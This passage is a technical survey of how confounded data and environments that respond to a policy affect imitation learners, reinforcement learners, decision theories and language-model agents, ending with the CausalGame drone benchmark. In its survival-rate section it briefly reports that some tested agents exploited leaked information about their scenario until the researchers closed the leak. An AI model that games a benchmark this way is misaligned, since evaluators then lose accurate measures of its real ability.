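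A dataset containing every possible sequence of pulls and rewards would have the same problem. Arm 3 would still be best in a third of the recordings that start with a losing pull of arm 3, but the model needs examples in which that share is 7.7%. Ortega and colleagues conclude that training from demonstrations alone requires assumptions about the confounder, and in 2021 they called such training an open problem.

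Such assumptions may be available. If each recording of the bandit contains hundreds of pulls, a designer who knows that each recording has one best arm can identify that arm from the expert's habits and work out the missing labels. In other cases, a causal diagram may show that the missing information does no harm. *Causal Machine Learning* (Kaddour, Lynch et al., 2022) describes graphical tests, developed by Junzhe Zhang, Daniel Kumor and Elias Bareinboim, for whether an imitator can match an expert who had more information. For example, a self-driving car with only cameras can't hear the horns that a human driver hears, but it might still be able to imitate the driver if its cameras show the danger that the horns signal.

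Another option, which needs no expert labels, is to let the learner act in the environment and compare its overall behaviour with the recordings. Swamy and colleagues prove that some methods of this kind also match the expert's average performance in the long run, if the hidden fact becomes identifiable and the learner can recover from its mistakes. Copying the recordings has no such guarantee, because the harm from early errors can persist.

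### Training on the model's own interactions

Douglas and colleagues stop using the expert after the initial training. The model acts, the environment responds, and the model trains on the resulting sequences. The new data are unconfounded, like the results of a bandit algorithm's own trials. In the new sequences from the prize-or-frog problem, half of the opened boxes contain a frog, so the model learns to predict a prize with probability one half.

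This works only if the new data dominate and the results are real. If half of the sequences came from the expert and half from the model, with no mark to tell them apart, the model would predict a prize with probability 0.75. If the model generated the results as well as the actions, it would write "prize" every time, and further training would reinforce the error.

Douglas and colleagues define the amount of delusion as

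λ = D_KL(p(a | s) ‖ p(a))

where s is the hidden state, p(a | s) is the policy of someone who sees it and p(a) is the policy of the model, which does not. D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ. For the two boxes it is ln 2, or 0.69. This definition captures how much the expert's choices depend on the hidden state, but not whether the model draws false conclusions from its own. A model that correctly treated its choice as an intervention would still open a box at random and would still score 0.69.

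The experiment measures the error more directly. A padlock has 15 switches, and a player flips one at a time until they match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code are the same in every game, and the last five are random. Experts know the whole code, so they never need to flip a switch twice. A small transformer trained on their games can learn the first ten digits but has to guess the rest. In the expert games, any of the last five switches was correct once flipped, so the model predicts that the lock will open after it flips them itself.

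The measure in this experiment is the divergence between the model's predicted probability that the lock opens and the correct one. Douglas and colleagues then trained the model further on its own games, with unsuccessful ones marked as failures, and compared it with a model trained only on random play:

| Training | Delusion measure | Games won |
|---|---|---|
| Expert games | 1.386 | 16.3% |
| Expert games, then its own | 0.177 | 17.1% |
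| Random play only | not reported | 0.05% |

Further training removed most of the false confidence but hardly improved play. A player who sets the first ten switches correctly and flips each of the last five once tries at most six of the 32 possible settings of those five, and so wins at most 18.75% of games. Both of the better models have win rates close to this. The paper suggests that a model that has seen its own failures can choose better strategies, such as trying more combinations, but the small gain suggests that this one mostly didn't.

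The same paper describes a related error about who will act *later*. In a three-round card game, a player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win, a heart in the first round wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. If the training data come from players who choose at random, a first diamond wins only a quarter of the time, because most of these players choose a heart later. Two-thirds of the winners started with a heart, so a model asked for a win starts with a heart two-thirds of the time. Yet if it started with a diamond, it would play two more diamonds and win.

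Here the hidden factor is the player's skill, and the model acts as if a worse player will take over. Douglas and colleagues call this predictor-policy incoherence. They prove that repeatedly training the model on its own successes leads to an optimal policy, provided every action starts with a nonzero probability and the model can see the state of the game. In the card game, the probability of starting with a diamond rises with each round of this training, from 1/3 to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5.

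Progress can be much slower when a good action is only slightly better than a bad one. Suppose the hospital's program starts by treating 44.6% of patients and retrains each round on only its own patients who recovered. Severity no longer affects who gets treatment, so each round multiplies the odds of treatment by 0.70/0.60. The program would treat 48% of patients after one round and need 16 rounds to pass 90%.

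A test on noughts and crosses gave the theory mixed support. When the model moved first, two rounds of further training raised its average score from 0.71 to 0.83, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. But the measure of incoherence also rose slightly, from 4.48 to 4.63. The theory predicts that incoherence disappears in the limit, though it need not fall at every step.

### What is known about current language models

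Douglas and colleagues expect both errors to shrink when companies train language models on their own output with reinforcement learning, but they did not test this on full-scale models. No published study from 2025 or 2026 appears to measure self-delusion directly in a language model trained this way. Such a study would need an expert with hidden information, and would check whether the model's estimate of that information changes merely because the model takes an action.

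The nearest measurement comes from Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025). In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, they gave small Gemma 2 models a written history of pulls and rewards from a ten-armed bandit. The smallest model, with two billion parameters, tended to choose whichever arm appeared most often in the history, even if its rewards were low. Reinforcement learning reduced the share of such choices from 70% to 35% when the history contained up to ten repetitions, but the share stayed high after many repetitions. A model with 27 billion parameters mostly avoided such choices without this training. The smallest model's behaviour resembles that of the stuck learners in the five-armed bandit, but there was no expert or hidden fact behind the repeated pulls, so the model may simply have copied a pattern.

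Other experiments put errors into a model's earlier output. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) asked models to keep a running total over many turns and edited the record of their previous answers. The next answer was less accurate when the record contained more mistakes, and larger models were affected at least as much as smaller ones. Models that reason at length before answering did not show the effect. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) found that inserted errors reduced the performance of every model tested except the reasoning model R1.

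That would fit the prediction about reinforcement learning, since developers use it to train reasoning models. But these models also write much more before they answer, which gives them a chance to recalculate. Other results are less favourable. *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) found that reasoning models could recognise unhelpful thoughts but recovered poorly when the same thoughts appeared in their own reasoning. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks and found that failed attempts in the context lowered performance by 10–20%. Neither outside feedback nor a successful check by the model removed the effect. *Pigeonholing* (2026) reports that earlier wrong answers can lead models into mistakes even on problems where they were initially confident.

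These experiments show that a model's earlier output affects its later answers and that the effect can be harmful, but not that the model treats this output as evidence of something its author knew. A running total involves no hidden fact for an expert to know, so the card game may be a closer comparison than the two boxes. A record full of mistakes suggests a careless author, and a model trained to continue text may continue it carelessly.

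## Learning when the environment responds to the policy

A program that advises thousands of people in the smoking lesion problem learns that smoking is harmless if it sometimes picks its advice by coin toss. The lesion doesn't influence the coin, so among people who follow random advice, the lesion is equally common in those who smoke and those who abstain.

In Newcomb's problem, the correlation can persist even when the learner chooses at random, because the predictor may foresee how the learner chooses, including any coin tosses. What the learner finds out then depends on whether the predictor forecasts the learner's policy, meaning the probability of each action, or the action that the learner actually draws.

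### A predictor that knows the policy

Suppose a learner plays Newcomb's problem for many rounds and takes one box with probability *p*. The predictor knows p but not the result of each random draw, and it fills the opaque box with probability p. Within a round, the learner's action and the contents of the box are then independent, so the averages are:

| p | Reward for one box | Reward for both | Average reward of the policy |
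|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 0.5 | $500,000 | $501,000 | $500,500 |
| 0.9 | $900,000 | $901,000 | $900,100 |
| 1 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 |

The last column is 1,000,000p + 1,000(1 − p), which is highest when the learner always takes one box. Yet in every row, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. The slope of the average reward shows how both can be true:

d(average reward)/dp = −1,000 + 1,000,000

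The −1,000 is the effect of taking one box more often while the forecast stays the same, and the 1,000,000 is the effect of the forecast changing with the policy. Exploration measures only the −1,000, because an exploratory action comes from the same policy as every other action in that round. A learner that gradually shifts towards the action with the better results therefore lowers p until it always takes both boxes and earns $1,000 a round. Standard policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities directly, also leave out the 1,000,000.

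The same thing can happen outside thought experiments. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors et al., 2021) gives the example of a self-driving car that tests careful driving on randomly chosen days. Other drivers don't know which days those are, so the experiment would probably show that careful driving prevents accidents and adds only a little time. But if all these cars always drive carefully, other drivers learn that they can cut in front of them. Journeys then take longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears.

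Pooling rounds played under different policies changes which action looks better in the learner's records. Suppose the learner plays 1,000 rounds with p = 0.9 and another 1,000 with p = 0.1. It takes one box 1,000 times in total, 900 of them while the opaque box is usually full, and wins an average of $820,000 per round. It also takes both boxes 1,000 times, 900 of them while the opaque box is usually empty, and wins an average of $181,000 per round. The ranking reverses because the learner's policy is a confounder, influencing both the action and the contents of the box. Here, acting on the pooled figures leads to the better policy.

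### A predictor that foresees each action

If the predictor instead forecasts the action the agent draws, and is right 95% of the time, taking one box pays $950,000 on average and taking both pays $51,000, whatever p is. Random exploration doesn't break this correlation, so an ordinary bandit algorithm learns to take one box. Bell and colleagues note that this version fits the standard reinforcement learning framework, in which rewards depend only on states and actions. They consider a predictor that knows the policy more realistic for AI systems, because someone who has read a program's code may know its probabilities but not its random draws. A predictor that also had the seed of the program's random-number generator could predict the draws too.

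If the predictor foresees the draw in a fraction *w* of rounds and otherwise knows only *p*, taking one box pays on average 1,000,000*w* − 1,000 more than taking both, at any fixed *p*. The learner therefore comes to prefer one box when the predictor foresees the draw in more than 0.1% of rounds (*w* > 0.001).

Meyer, Feldmaier and Shen (2016), in *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles*, simulated a related choice. An underwater robot decides whether to repair an oil leak while a partner decides about a second leak. The robot loses 2,000 if both repair, 3,000 if neither does, 4,000 if it repairs alone and 1,000 if only the partner repairs. In the version based on Newcomb's problem, the partner's choice matched the robot's with a fixed probability. The robot's two choices have equal conditional expected value when that probability is 0.75. Over 10,000 rounds,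 two standard learners came to repair when it was well above 0.75 and not to repair when it was well below.

In a second version, based on the prisoner's dilemma, the partner repaired with a fixed probability whatever the robot did. The same algorithms then learned not to repair when each robot was penalized only for its own losses. The difference therefore came entirely from how the simulation linked the partner's choice to the robot's.

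### Why value-based learners end up with ratifiable policies

Bell and colleagues give a general account of learning when the predictor knows the policy. In the standard framework, a function T(s, a) gives the probability of each next state after action a in state s, and R(s, a, s′) gives the reward. In their Newcomblike decision process, both functions also depend on the policy π, so they become T(s, a, π) and R(s, a, s′, π).

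They study value-based learners, which estimate the future reward Q(a | s) of each action in each state. In the common method of Q-learning, the estimate moves a little after every step towards the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state:

Q(a | s) ← (1 − α) Q(a | s) + α [r + γ max_a′ Q(a′ | s′)]

A learner also needs a rule for turning estimates into actions. An ε-greedy learner usually takes the action with the highest estimate, but tries another with a small probability ε. A softmax learner chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(Q/β), where Q is the action's estimate and β is the temperature. At high temperatures it chooses almost uniformly at random, and as the temperature falls it increasingly favours the action with the highest estimate.

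Let q_π(a | s) be the true value of an action when the environment responds to policy π. Bell and colleagues call a policy strongly ratifiable if it takes only actions with the highest q_π in each state. This is Jeffrey's test for single choices, with the policy as the decision and the drawn action as the act. Their main theorem covers learners whose choices become greedy in the long run and whose estimates become accurate if their policy settles. Any policy such a learner converges to is strongly ratifiable in the states it keeps visiting. The proof is short:

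1. Suppose the policy converges to π, and π sometimes takes action a although b is better, so that q_π(b) > q_π(a).
2. The estimates approach the true values, so from some point on Q(b) exceeds Q(a) by a definite margin.
3. A learner that becomes greedy then takes a with a probability that falls to zero, which contradicts the assumption in step 1.

If the predictor knows the policy, the only strongly ratifiable policy in Newcomb's problem is to always take both boxes. A learner covered by the theorem therefore cannot converge to the best policy.

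This result doesn't apply to a learner that stops exploring, because its estimates for actions it no longer takes can stay wrong. Bell and colleagues prove that such a learner must still meet a weaker condition, that all the actions its final policy takes are equally good. Always taking one box meets this condition because it involves only one action. So a lack of exploration, which kept the hospital's program on a bad policy, could keep a learner on the best policy here.

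In some environments, neither kind of learner can reach the best policy. In one example, a learner takes the first of two actions with probability x. Each action loses 100(x − ½)², and the first also earns 1. The best policy is x = 0.505, which earns about 0.50 on average. But the first action always earns 1 more than the second, so no policy that mixes the two can last. A learner that keeps exploring can settle only on always taking the first action, which earns −24.

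### Learners that never settle

Every Newcomblike process in which T and R change continuously with the policy has a strongly ratifiable policy, but a learner may be unable to reach it. For example, in a version of Death in Damascus with no penalty for travelling, survival gives a reward of 10 and Death goes to each city with the probability that the agent's policy assigns to that city. Choosing each city half the time is both the best policy and the only ratifiable one. An ε-greedy learner can't adopt this policy because it always gives one city a probability of 1 − ε, so its policy never converges.

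Bell and colleagues tested a softmax learner, which can mix its actions, on a variant in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. The best policy, again the only ratifiable one, is to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time. The learner reliably found this policy within 5,000 rounds if the temperature fell slowly enough, but often failed when the temperature fell faster.

Lowering the softmax temperature slowly doesn't guarantee convergence. Bell and colleagues constructed a three-action environment, the Repellor Problem, in which the only ratifiable policy is to choose all three actions equally often. Near that policy, an action's reward rises with the learner's probability of taking it. Any small imbalance therefore grows, and they prove that a softmax learner almost surely never converges.

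They suspect the same of a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1 and a loss −10, and the opponent plays from the learner's own policy. They have no proof, but five runs with each type of learner kept oscillating. The game also shows that a ratifiable policy can be far from the best one. Mixing evenly is ratifiable but earns −3 per round on average, while always playing rock always draws and earns 0. A learner cannot stay with rock, because paper would beat an opponent who always plays rock.

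A learner can benefit from never settling on a policy. Suppose an ε-greedy learner that averages all its past rewards is mostly taking one box in Newcomb's problem. When it occasionally explores by taking both boxes, it gets about $1,001,000, so taking both eventually looks better and it switches. The predictor then leaves the opaque box empty, and the learner gets only $1,000 in the next round. That one round cancels the advantage built up over about 1,000 exploratory trials, so the learner soon switches back. Its policy never converges, in line with the theorem, but it takes one box in nearly every round. The conditions that Bell and colleagues derive for long-run action frequencies allow this outcome. They also allow a learner to get stuck taking both boxes if its exploration fades before it has seen one-boxing pay.

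### Comparing whole policies

A learner can measure the missing 1,000,000 by comparing policies instead of actions. It could play with p = 0.4 for a while, then with p = 0.6, and find that the average reward rose from $400,600 to $600,400. This works only if the predictor updates its forecast each time the policy changes.

Performative reinforcement learning studies environments that respond to the deployed policy. The usual method is repeated retraining, which deploys a policy, finds the best policy for the resulting environment, deploys that one, and repeats. If this process converges, the final policy is performatively stable, meaning that it is optimal in the environment it brings about. Performative stability is close to ratifiability. In Newcomb's problem, retraining produces a policy of taking both boxes at the first step, and further retraining doesn't change it.

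Chen and Huang (2025), in *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, look for the policy with the highest reward after the environment has responded to it. Their algorithm deploys slightly different policies, estimates from the results how total reward changes with the policy, and adjusts the policy to increase that reward. They prove that it efficiently finds a nearly optimal policy if the environment responds smoothly, every state comes up often enough, and the objective includes a large enough bonus for random choice.

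For a single-step Newcomb's problem with rewards scaled to at most 1, the bonus condition requires a bonus so large that the best policy with that bonus takes one box only about 54% of the time. But the condition is sufficient, not necessary. Average reward in Newcomb's problem always rises with p, the probability of taking one box, so a learner that follows this slope reaches p = 1 without any bonus.

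The newest work still mostly concerns stability. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) studies a learner that draws a policy at random from a mixture before each episode, in an environment that responds to the policy drawn. A mixture is globally stable if no single alternative policy would earn more, on average, in the environments that the mixture's policies create. This test doesn't evaluate the alternative in the environment it would itself create. In Newcomb's problem, it therefore credits a policy of taking both boxes with the million dollars that the predictor left for a one-boxer. By this measure, always taking both boxes earns more than a mixture by $1,000 times the mixture's average probability of taking one box, so the only stable mixture always takes both.

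Mandal proves that a learner can always approach local stability, which is weaker than global stability because it counts only the states that the deployed policies visit. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T deployments, even if the environment responds abruptly. In some environments with several states, no mixture of policies comes close to global stability. With only one state, as in Newcomb's problem, the two properties coincide, so the learner is guaranteed to approach the policy that earns $1,000.

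### The infra-Bayesian agent

Infra-Bayesianism is a decision framework for agents whose hypotheses may all be wrong. A Bayesian agent gives each hypothesis a probability and averages over them. An infra-Bayesian agent can also hold a set of hypotheses without assigning them probabilities, and it judges a policy by the worst expected reward in that set. Suppose one slot machine pays with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, another pays the same amount with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8, and an unknown mechanism picks new values every round. The agent plays the second machine because its lowest possible probability of paying is higher. When an observation rules out some possibilities, the agent keeps a record of the reward it expected from them so that its later choices stay consistent with its original plan.

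Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, built a small agent of this kind and tried it on Newcomb's problem with $1 in the transparent box and $10 as the possible prize. The agent considers a range of values of p. If the predictor has accuracy r, it forecasts one box with probability p(2r − 1) + (1 − r), and the policy earns

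10 [p(2r − 1) + (1 − r)] + (1 − p)

This rises with p exactly when r is above 0.55. In simulations, the agent took one box above that accuracy and both boxes below it. With Nozick's payoffs, the same calculation gives a threshold of 50.05%, as under EDT.

Aryal and colleagues say their agent outperforms classical decision theories here. It earns more than CDT, but they acknowledge that EDT also takes one box, in their view for the wrong reason. The result also provides little evidence about learning, because the agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start. It had nothing to learn and no uncertainty for its worst-case rule to act on. Any agent that calculated the expected reward of each policy would have made the same choices.

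The learning test used a different problem, without a predictor, in which the better of two slot machines might occasionally cause a loss of 1,000. In worlds that were nearly always dangerous, the infra-Bayesian agent had a median regret of about 10, compared with 610 for a greedy Bayesian agent that wrongly expected safety. In worlds that were nearly always safe, the infra-Bayesian agent's caution raised its median regret to about 40, compared with 0.4 for a Bayesian agent with accurate beliefs.

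### Evidential and causal choice over several steps

An agent that makes a series of decisions could treat its next action as evidence, or its whole plan. *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory* defines a version of EDT for each. Let *h* be the history so far, *a* the next action and *e* the next observation. The agent predicts e using

- P(e | h, a) in action-evidential decision theory
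- P(e | h, a, later policy) in policy-evidential decision theory
- P(e | h, do(a)) in causal decision theory.

The agent picks the policy with the highest expected total reward, assuming it will use the same rule at every later step. CDT has only one version, because an intervention on later actions gives no evidence about what the agent will observe before taking them.

The history h includes the agent's own past actions, and all three rules treat these as evidence about hidden facts. A causal agent therefore ignores what an action would indicate about those facts while deciding, but takes it into account one step later. The paper assumes that the hidden fact influenced the action. When it did not, Ortega and colleagues call such an update self-delusion.

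In one of the paper's worked problems, half of all agents have a parasite that makes them more likely to pet kittens. An agent can pay a doctor 4 to be certain of avoiding the illness, which lowers its payoff by 10. Petting a kitten adds 1. An infected agent that skips the doctor meets a kitten 20% of the time and otherwise falls ill immediately, while a healthy agent always meets one. Among agents that meet a kitten, 80% of the infected ones and 20% of the healthy ones pet it.

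Seeing the doctor has a value of −4. A causal agent would pet the kitten and values skipping the doctor at −4.4, so it sees the doctor. An action-evidential agent would leave the kitten alone and values skipping the doctor at −4.3, so it also goes. The policy-evidential agent already counts its plan not to pet any kitten as a sign of health, so it values skipping the doctor at −3.5 and doesn't go.

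That last figure depends on an arbitrary detail. The model includes a second action even for agents that have already fallen ill, when it no longer matters, and gives the planned action a probability of one half. This halves the weight of the cases in which the agent falls ill at once. If agents in those cases always took the planned action, skipping the doctor would be worth −5.1, and the policy-evidential agent would pay for the doctor like the others. If the agent could condition directly on being disposed not to pet kittens, its chance of infection would fall to 20%, and skipping the doctor would be worth −2. The paper's informal explanation matches this calculation better than it matches the paper's own formula.

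The other worked problem adds an earlier step to Newcomb's problem, with a predictor that is right 99% of the time. Before the prediction, the agent can pay $300,000 to sign a contract that will cost it a further $2,000 if it takes both boxes. Both evidential agents refuse because they would take one box anyway, and they expect $990,000. The causal agent knows that it would take both boxes without the contract, which it values at $501,000 because it gives the opaque box an even chance of being full. With the contract it would take one box, and the predictor would foresee this, so the agent signs and expects $700,000.

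In another variant, the agent may look into the opaque box before choosing. Both evidential agents decline, like the evidential player who pays to keep the contents hidden. They expect $990,000 from taking one box without looking, and less from looking, after which they would take both boxes. The action-evidential agent expects $501,000 from looking because it thinks the box is equally likely to be full or empty. The policy-evidential agent expects only $11,000 because it treats its plan to take both boxes as evidence that the box is empty. The paper counts taking one box and petting the kitten as the winning choices, and concludes that neither theory is a complete answer.

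### When an overseer computes the score

In these problems the reward is whatever the agent wins, but designers often train an agent on scores from an overseer, which can be a person or a program. *Approval-directed agency and the decision theory of Newcomb-like problems* (Oesterheld, 2019) analyses an agent that tries to maximise such a score when the overseer scores each action by the expected value of its outcome. The overseer and the agent may use different decision theories. The overseer can calculate the expected value with P(· | a) or P(· | do(a)), and the agent can predict its score with either.

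If the overseer sees how much money the agent won, both of the overseer's formulas give that amount. The agent then in effect maximises money, and its own decision theory determines whether it takes one box or both.

If the overseer sees only the action, each action has a fixed score, apart from the effect of any private information the overseer uses. An evidential overseer who trusts a 95% accurate predictor scores one-boxing at 950,000 and two-boxing at 51,000. A causal overseer who thinks the opaque box has an even chance of being full scores them at 500,000 and 501,000. The agent's own decision theory no longer matters, because an action gets the same score whether the agent treats it as evidence or as an intervention.

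A causal overseer wants the agent to take both boxes, but accurate scores will train it to take one. After seeing the agent take both, the overseer believes that it probably won only $1,000, and its expected winnings are $51,000. To train the agent to take both boxes, the overseer must give it a score of 501,000, which is 450,000 more than the accurate score.

The hospital has the same problem if a reviewer scores treatment decisions before anyone knows whether the patients recovered. If the reviewer takes the scores from the bottom row of the hospital's records, the program learns to withhold the treatment, and exploration can't correct this because recoveries don't affect the scores. If the reviewer waits and bases the scores on actual recoveries, a program that explores learns to treat.

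Oesterheld advises that the overseer score actions before making new observations if designers want its decision theory to prevail. He notes that this makes the scores less accurate and may slow learning. His analysis covers single decisions by an agent that already has a model of the world and follows CDT or EDT. He leaves open which theory, if either, describes current learning algorithms.

### Which decision theory a training method produces

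Researchers have made both claims about reinforcement learning. Bell and colleagues cite earlier work in which learners assign values directly to whatever they choose, and end up with the choice that has the highest evidential expected utility. Others call online reinforcement learning causal, because exploration sets actions independently of hidden factors. Each claim is right for some training set-ups. XOR blackmail, in which a predictor's letter links a homeowner's payment to the absence of termites, helps to tell them apart:

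| Training set-up | Smoking lesion | Newcomb's problem | XOR blackmail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the best action in other people's records | Abstain | One box | Pay |
| Explore; the predictor foresees each action | Smoke | One box | Pay |
| Explore and settle; the predictor knows only the policy | Smoke | Both boxes | Refuse |
| Compare whole policies; the predictor knows the policy | Smoke | One box | Refuse |
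| Score actions with P(· \| a) | Abstain | One box | Pay |
| Score actions with P(· \| do(a)) | Smoke | Both boxes | Refuse |

The rows for other people's records and for scores based on P(· | a) match EDT as its critics describe it, where the agent takes population frequencies as its beliefs. A learner that explores against a predictor who foresees each action also behaves like EDT, but its evidence comes from its own random choices, so it doesn't make the mistake about smoking. In effect, it runs Price's test of whether a correlation remains when a random device makes the choice.

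A causal decision theorist could answer that this learner treats its action as a cause of the reward. The learner's data can't confirm or refute this, because the rewards are the same whether the box fills because of a forecast or because of the action. The learner more clearly follows CDT when the predictor knows only the policy, because it then learns the effect of each action with the forecast held fixed, which is the quantity to maximise under CDT.

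The learner that compares whole policies matches neither theory. It smokes, takes one box and refuses to pay, as functional decision theory recommends, without needing a theory of which parts of the world depend on its decision procedure. But it needs a lot of experience when policies have similar average results. If 10% of houses have termites, refusing to pay saves an average of $900 per round, while termite damage gives losses a standard deviation of about $300,000 per round. The learner would have to try each policy for nearly 900,000 rounds before the difference reached two standard errors.

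## Tests of language-model agents on confounded data

The learners in earlier sections follow fixed rules, so a short calculation shows what each will do with confounded data. A language-model agent (a language model that can call tools to run code or experiments) has no such rule. Its training data probably includes many warnings that correlation isn't causation, but it may still choose whichever option has the best past results.

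*CausalGame* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 language models with a game about designing drones. It gave each model misleading flight records and a small budget for experiments, then measured how many drones survived with the model's final design.

### The drone game

The agent chooses how much armour to put on seven components: engine, wing, body, cockpit, antenna, camera and gun. In most scenarios it starts with records of earlier flights. It can then send out 200 drones in up to ten deployments, choosing a design for each. After a deployment it learns how many drones survived, but sees the damage only on the survivors. Finally it submits one design, and the simulator flies 1,000 drones with it. The agent wins if at least 75% survive (55% in one scenario).

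A hidden causal model determines the results through a set of equations linking weather, damage, detection and survival. Thirteen of the 14 scenarios belong to two families.

In the antenna family, 80% of flights meet a storm, which can damage the antenna. A working antenna emits signals that help enemies find the drone. If *d* is the damage a storm would do without armour, *x* the armour on the antenna and *b* a baseline probability, then

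antenna health = max(0, 50 − d + min(3.5x, 0.8d))

chance of detection = b + 0.75 × health/50 if the antenna still works, and 0.3b if it doesn't

If a storm would do 50 points of damage, armour has these effects:

| Antenna armour | Health after the storm | Added chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | None (the drone is harder to find) |
| 5 | 17.5 | 26 points |
| 10 | 35 | 53 points |
| 12 or more | 40 | 60 points |

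About 82% of drones survive under the best design, which leaves the antenna without armour. But drones with working antennas get shot down more often, so most survivors have damaged antennas, and an agent that looks at the damage will want to armour them.

In the deployment zone family, each zone has an altitude and a level of electromagnetic interference, which can cut off a drone's communications. The agent sees the altitude but not the interference. Low zones have more interference, so low-flying drones are lost more often, and a better engine seems to be the solution. The family is based on the nineteenth-century observation that people on higher ground caught cholera less often, although the real cause was contaminated water lower down.

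What helps is a shield (an eighth component in this family) and a signal filter, one of five optional modules. If *e* is the interference, *s* the shield's armour, and *r* is 0.55 with the filter and 0 with any other module, then

remaining interference = e × [1 − min(0.015s + r, 0.95)]

chance of communication failure = max(0, 1.5 × (remaining interference − 0.1))

At an interference level of 0.6, communications fail 75% of the time, regardless of how good the engine is. A shield with 25 points of armour lowers the failure rate to 41%, the filter lowers it to 26%, and both together lower it to zero. The zone has the same role here as severity has in the hospital.

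### From flight records to a wrong design

Chen and colleagues show a failed run by the model MiMo-V2-Flash in one of the antenna scenarios. The agent received records of 35 flights, all with antenna armour of 5. Enemies had hit drones only at wind speeds of 27 metres per second or less, and never at 41 or more. The pattern arose because strong wind breaks the antenna, which hides the drone. The agent instead concluded that calm weather made drones easier to target and that the antenna was too weak.

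The agent raised the antenna's armour to 15, and nine of the 20 drones it sent out survived. It then strengthened the camera and gun as well, and 12 of 30 survived. After more tests it submitted a design with antenna armour of 10, and 53.2% of the drones survived. It would have won if it had submitted the design from the records unchanged.

The agent itself chose the armour, so its experiments weren't confounded, and the poor results were sound evidence against its theory. But it misread them as a sign that the drone needed more armour elsewhere.

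In the basic antenna scenario, GPT-OSS-120B started from the same theory. When only six of ten drones survived with antenna armour of 20, it tried 0, and 17 of 20 survived. It worked out that a functioning antenna reveals the drone. Its final design had a survival rate of 82.5%.

Such comparisons are unreliable with small batches. If two designs have true survival rates of 82% and 53%, the expected gap is about two standard errors with 20 drones per design and more than four with 100. The budget is therefore large enough to answer only one question reliably.

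### Survival rates

Each of the 30 models played every scenario three times. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average survival rate, 68.0%, followed by GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 (with high reasoning effort) at 67.8%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had the lowest, at 49.5%. The other models included Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Qwen3.7 Max. Some agents exploited leaked information about their scenario, so Chen and colleagues closed the leak and report scores from the corrected version.

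The best designs have calculated survival rates of 78–85%, depending on the scenario family. Rules that involve no learning do slightly worse than most agents. Submitting the starting design unchanged gives 49.0%, choosing armour at random 52.0%, and setting every component to the maximum 52.7%. When a language model analysed ten random deployments instead of planning its own, the average was 57.5%. Letting a model reason for longer made little difference. GPT-5.5 scored 66.8% at its normal setting, 67.8% at high effort and 65.4% at the highest.

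The agents handle misleading correlations better than the gap between 68.0% and the optimum suggests. Two scenarios change the environment between the experiments and the final test, so the experiments can't reveal the change. The models averaged only 32.7% and 25.3% on these scenarios. Without them, Claude Opus 4.5 averages 74.4%.

The stated optima aren't reliable upper limits either. In one antenna scenario, Grok 4.1 Fast averaged 92.6% over 3,000 drones, which is too far above the stated 85% to be luck. In four of the deployment zone scenarios, an agent can win without learning that interference exists. It can put maximum armour on everything, which wins with a survival rate of about 78% because a full shield removes three quarters of the interference.

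### The confounder and Simpson's paradox variants

Both families have variants that change one feature of the basic scenario. The average survival rates across all 30 models were:

| Variant | Antenna | Deployment zone |
|---|---|---|
| Basic scenario | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| Simpson's paradox in the records | 71.1% | 60.5% |
| Pressure to use more armour | 70.7% | 62.4% |
| No records of earlier flights | 71.3% | 64.3% |
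| No selection bias | 74.3% | 70.8% |

Chen and colleagues label the second and third rows as hidden-confounder scenarios. The four scores in those rows average 66.2%, compared with 63.8% for the basic scenarios, so the added confounder didn't make the game harder. When models had to answer in a single turn, the Simpson's paradox variant lowered the antenna score from 70.2% to 64.0% but raised the other score slightly.

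These comparisons can't isolate the effect of confounding. The basic deployment zone scenario already has a hidden confounder, the zone, although the scenario isn't labeled as confounded. The Simpson's paradox variant also strengthens the selection bias that comes from seeing only survivors, so part of the reversal comes from which drones return, as in the example of the two coin tosses.

In both families, the agents did about four points better without any records. This fits the earlier result that a greedy learner can do worse with a confounded log than with no log.

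### How biased data leads to more biased data

Removing the selection bias raised the average in the basic scenarios from 63.8% to 72.5% for agents that worked over many turns, and from 65.4% to 72.6% for models that answered in one turn. Chen and colleagues suggest that the bias builds up over turns. In the antenna scenario, this would happen as follows:

1. The agent sees that most survivors have damaged antennas and decides that antennas need more armour.
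2. It spends its next deployments on designs with strong antennas.
3. The new data come only from such designs, so the agent has no results for an unprotected antenna to compare them with.
4. Within each batch it again sees damage only on survivors, which seems to confirm that antennas are a weak point.
5. It makes small changes to the armour and uses up its budget without trying zero.

This differs from self-delusion because the early belief causes harm by determining which data the agent collects, as happened with the hospital's greedy program.

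The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Removing the bias helped the many-turn agents by only 1.5 points more than it helped the single-turn models, and the two setups also differed in their tools and instructions. To test the idea directly, an experimenter could let one group of agents choose the deployments, then show a second group the same final data all at once.

### Whether the agents understood the mechanism

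Each agent also had to explain its design. Three language models graded the explanations out of 16 points, 11 of them for causal reasoning: identifying the true mechanism, pointing out the misleading correlation, and giving a testable chain of causes. On each of these criteria, 5–7% of sessions got full credit and 87–92% got none. Agents often failed to give a correct explanation even when their designs succeeded.

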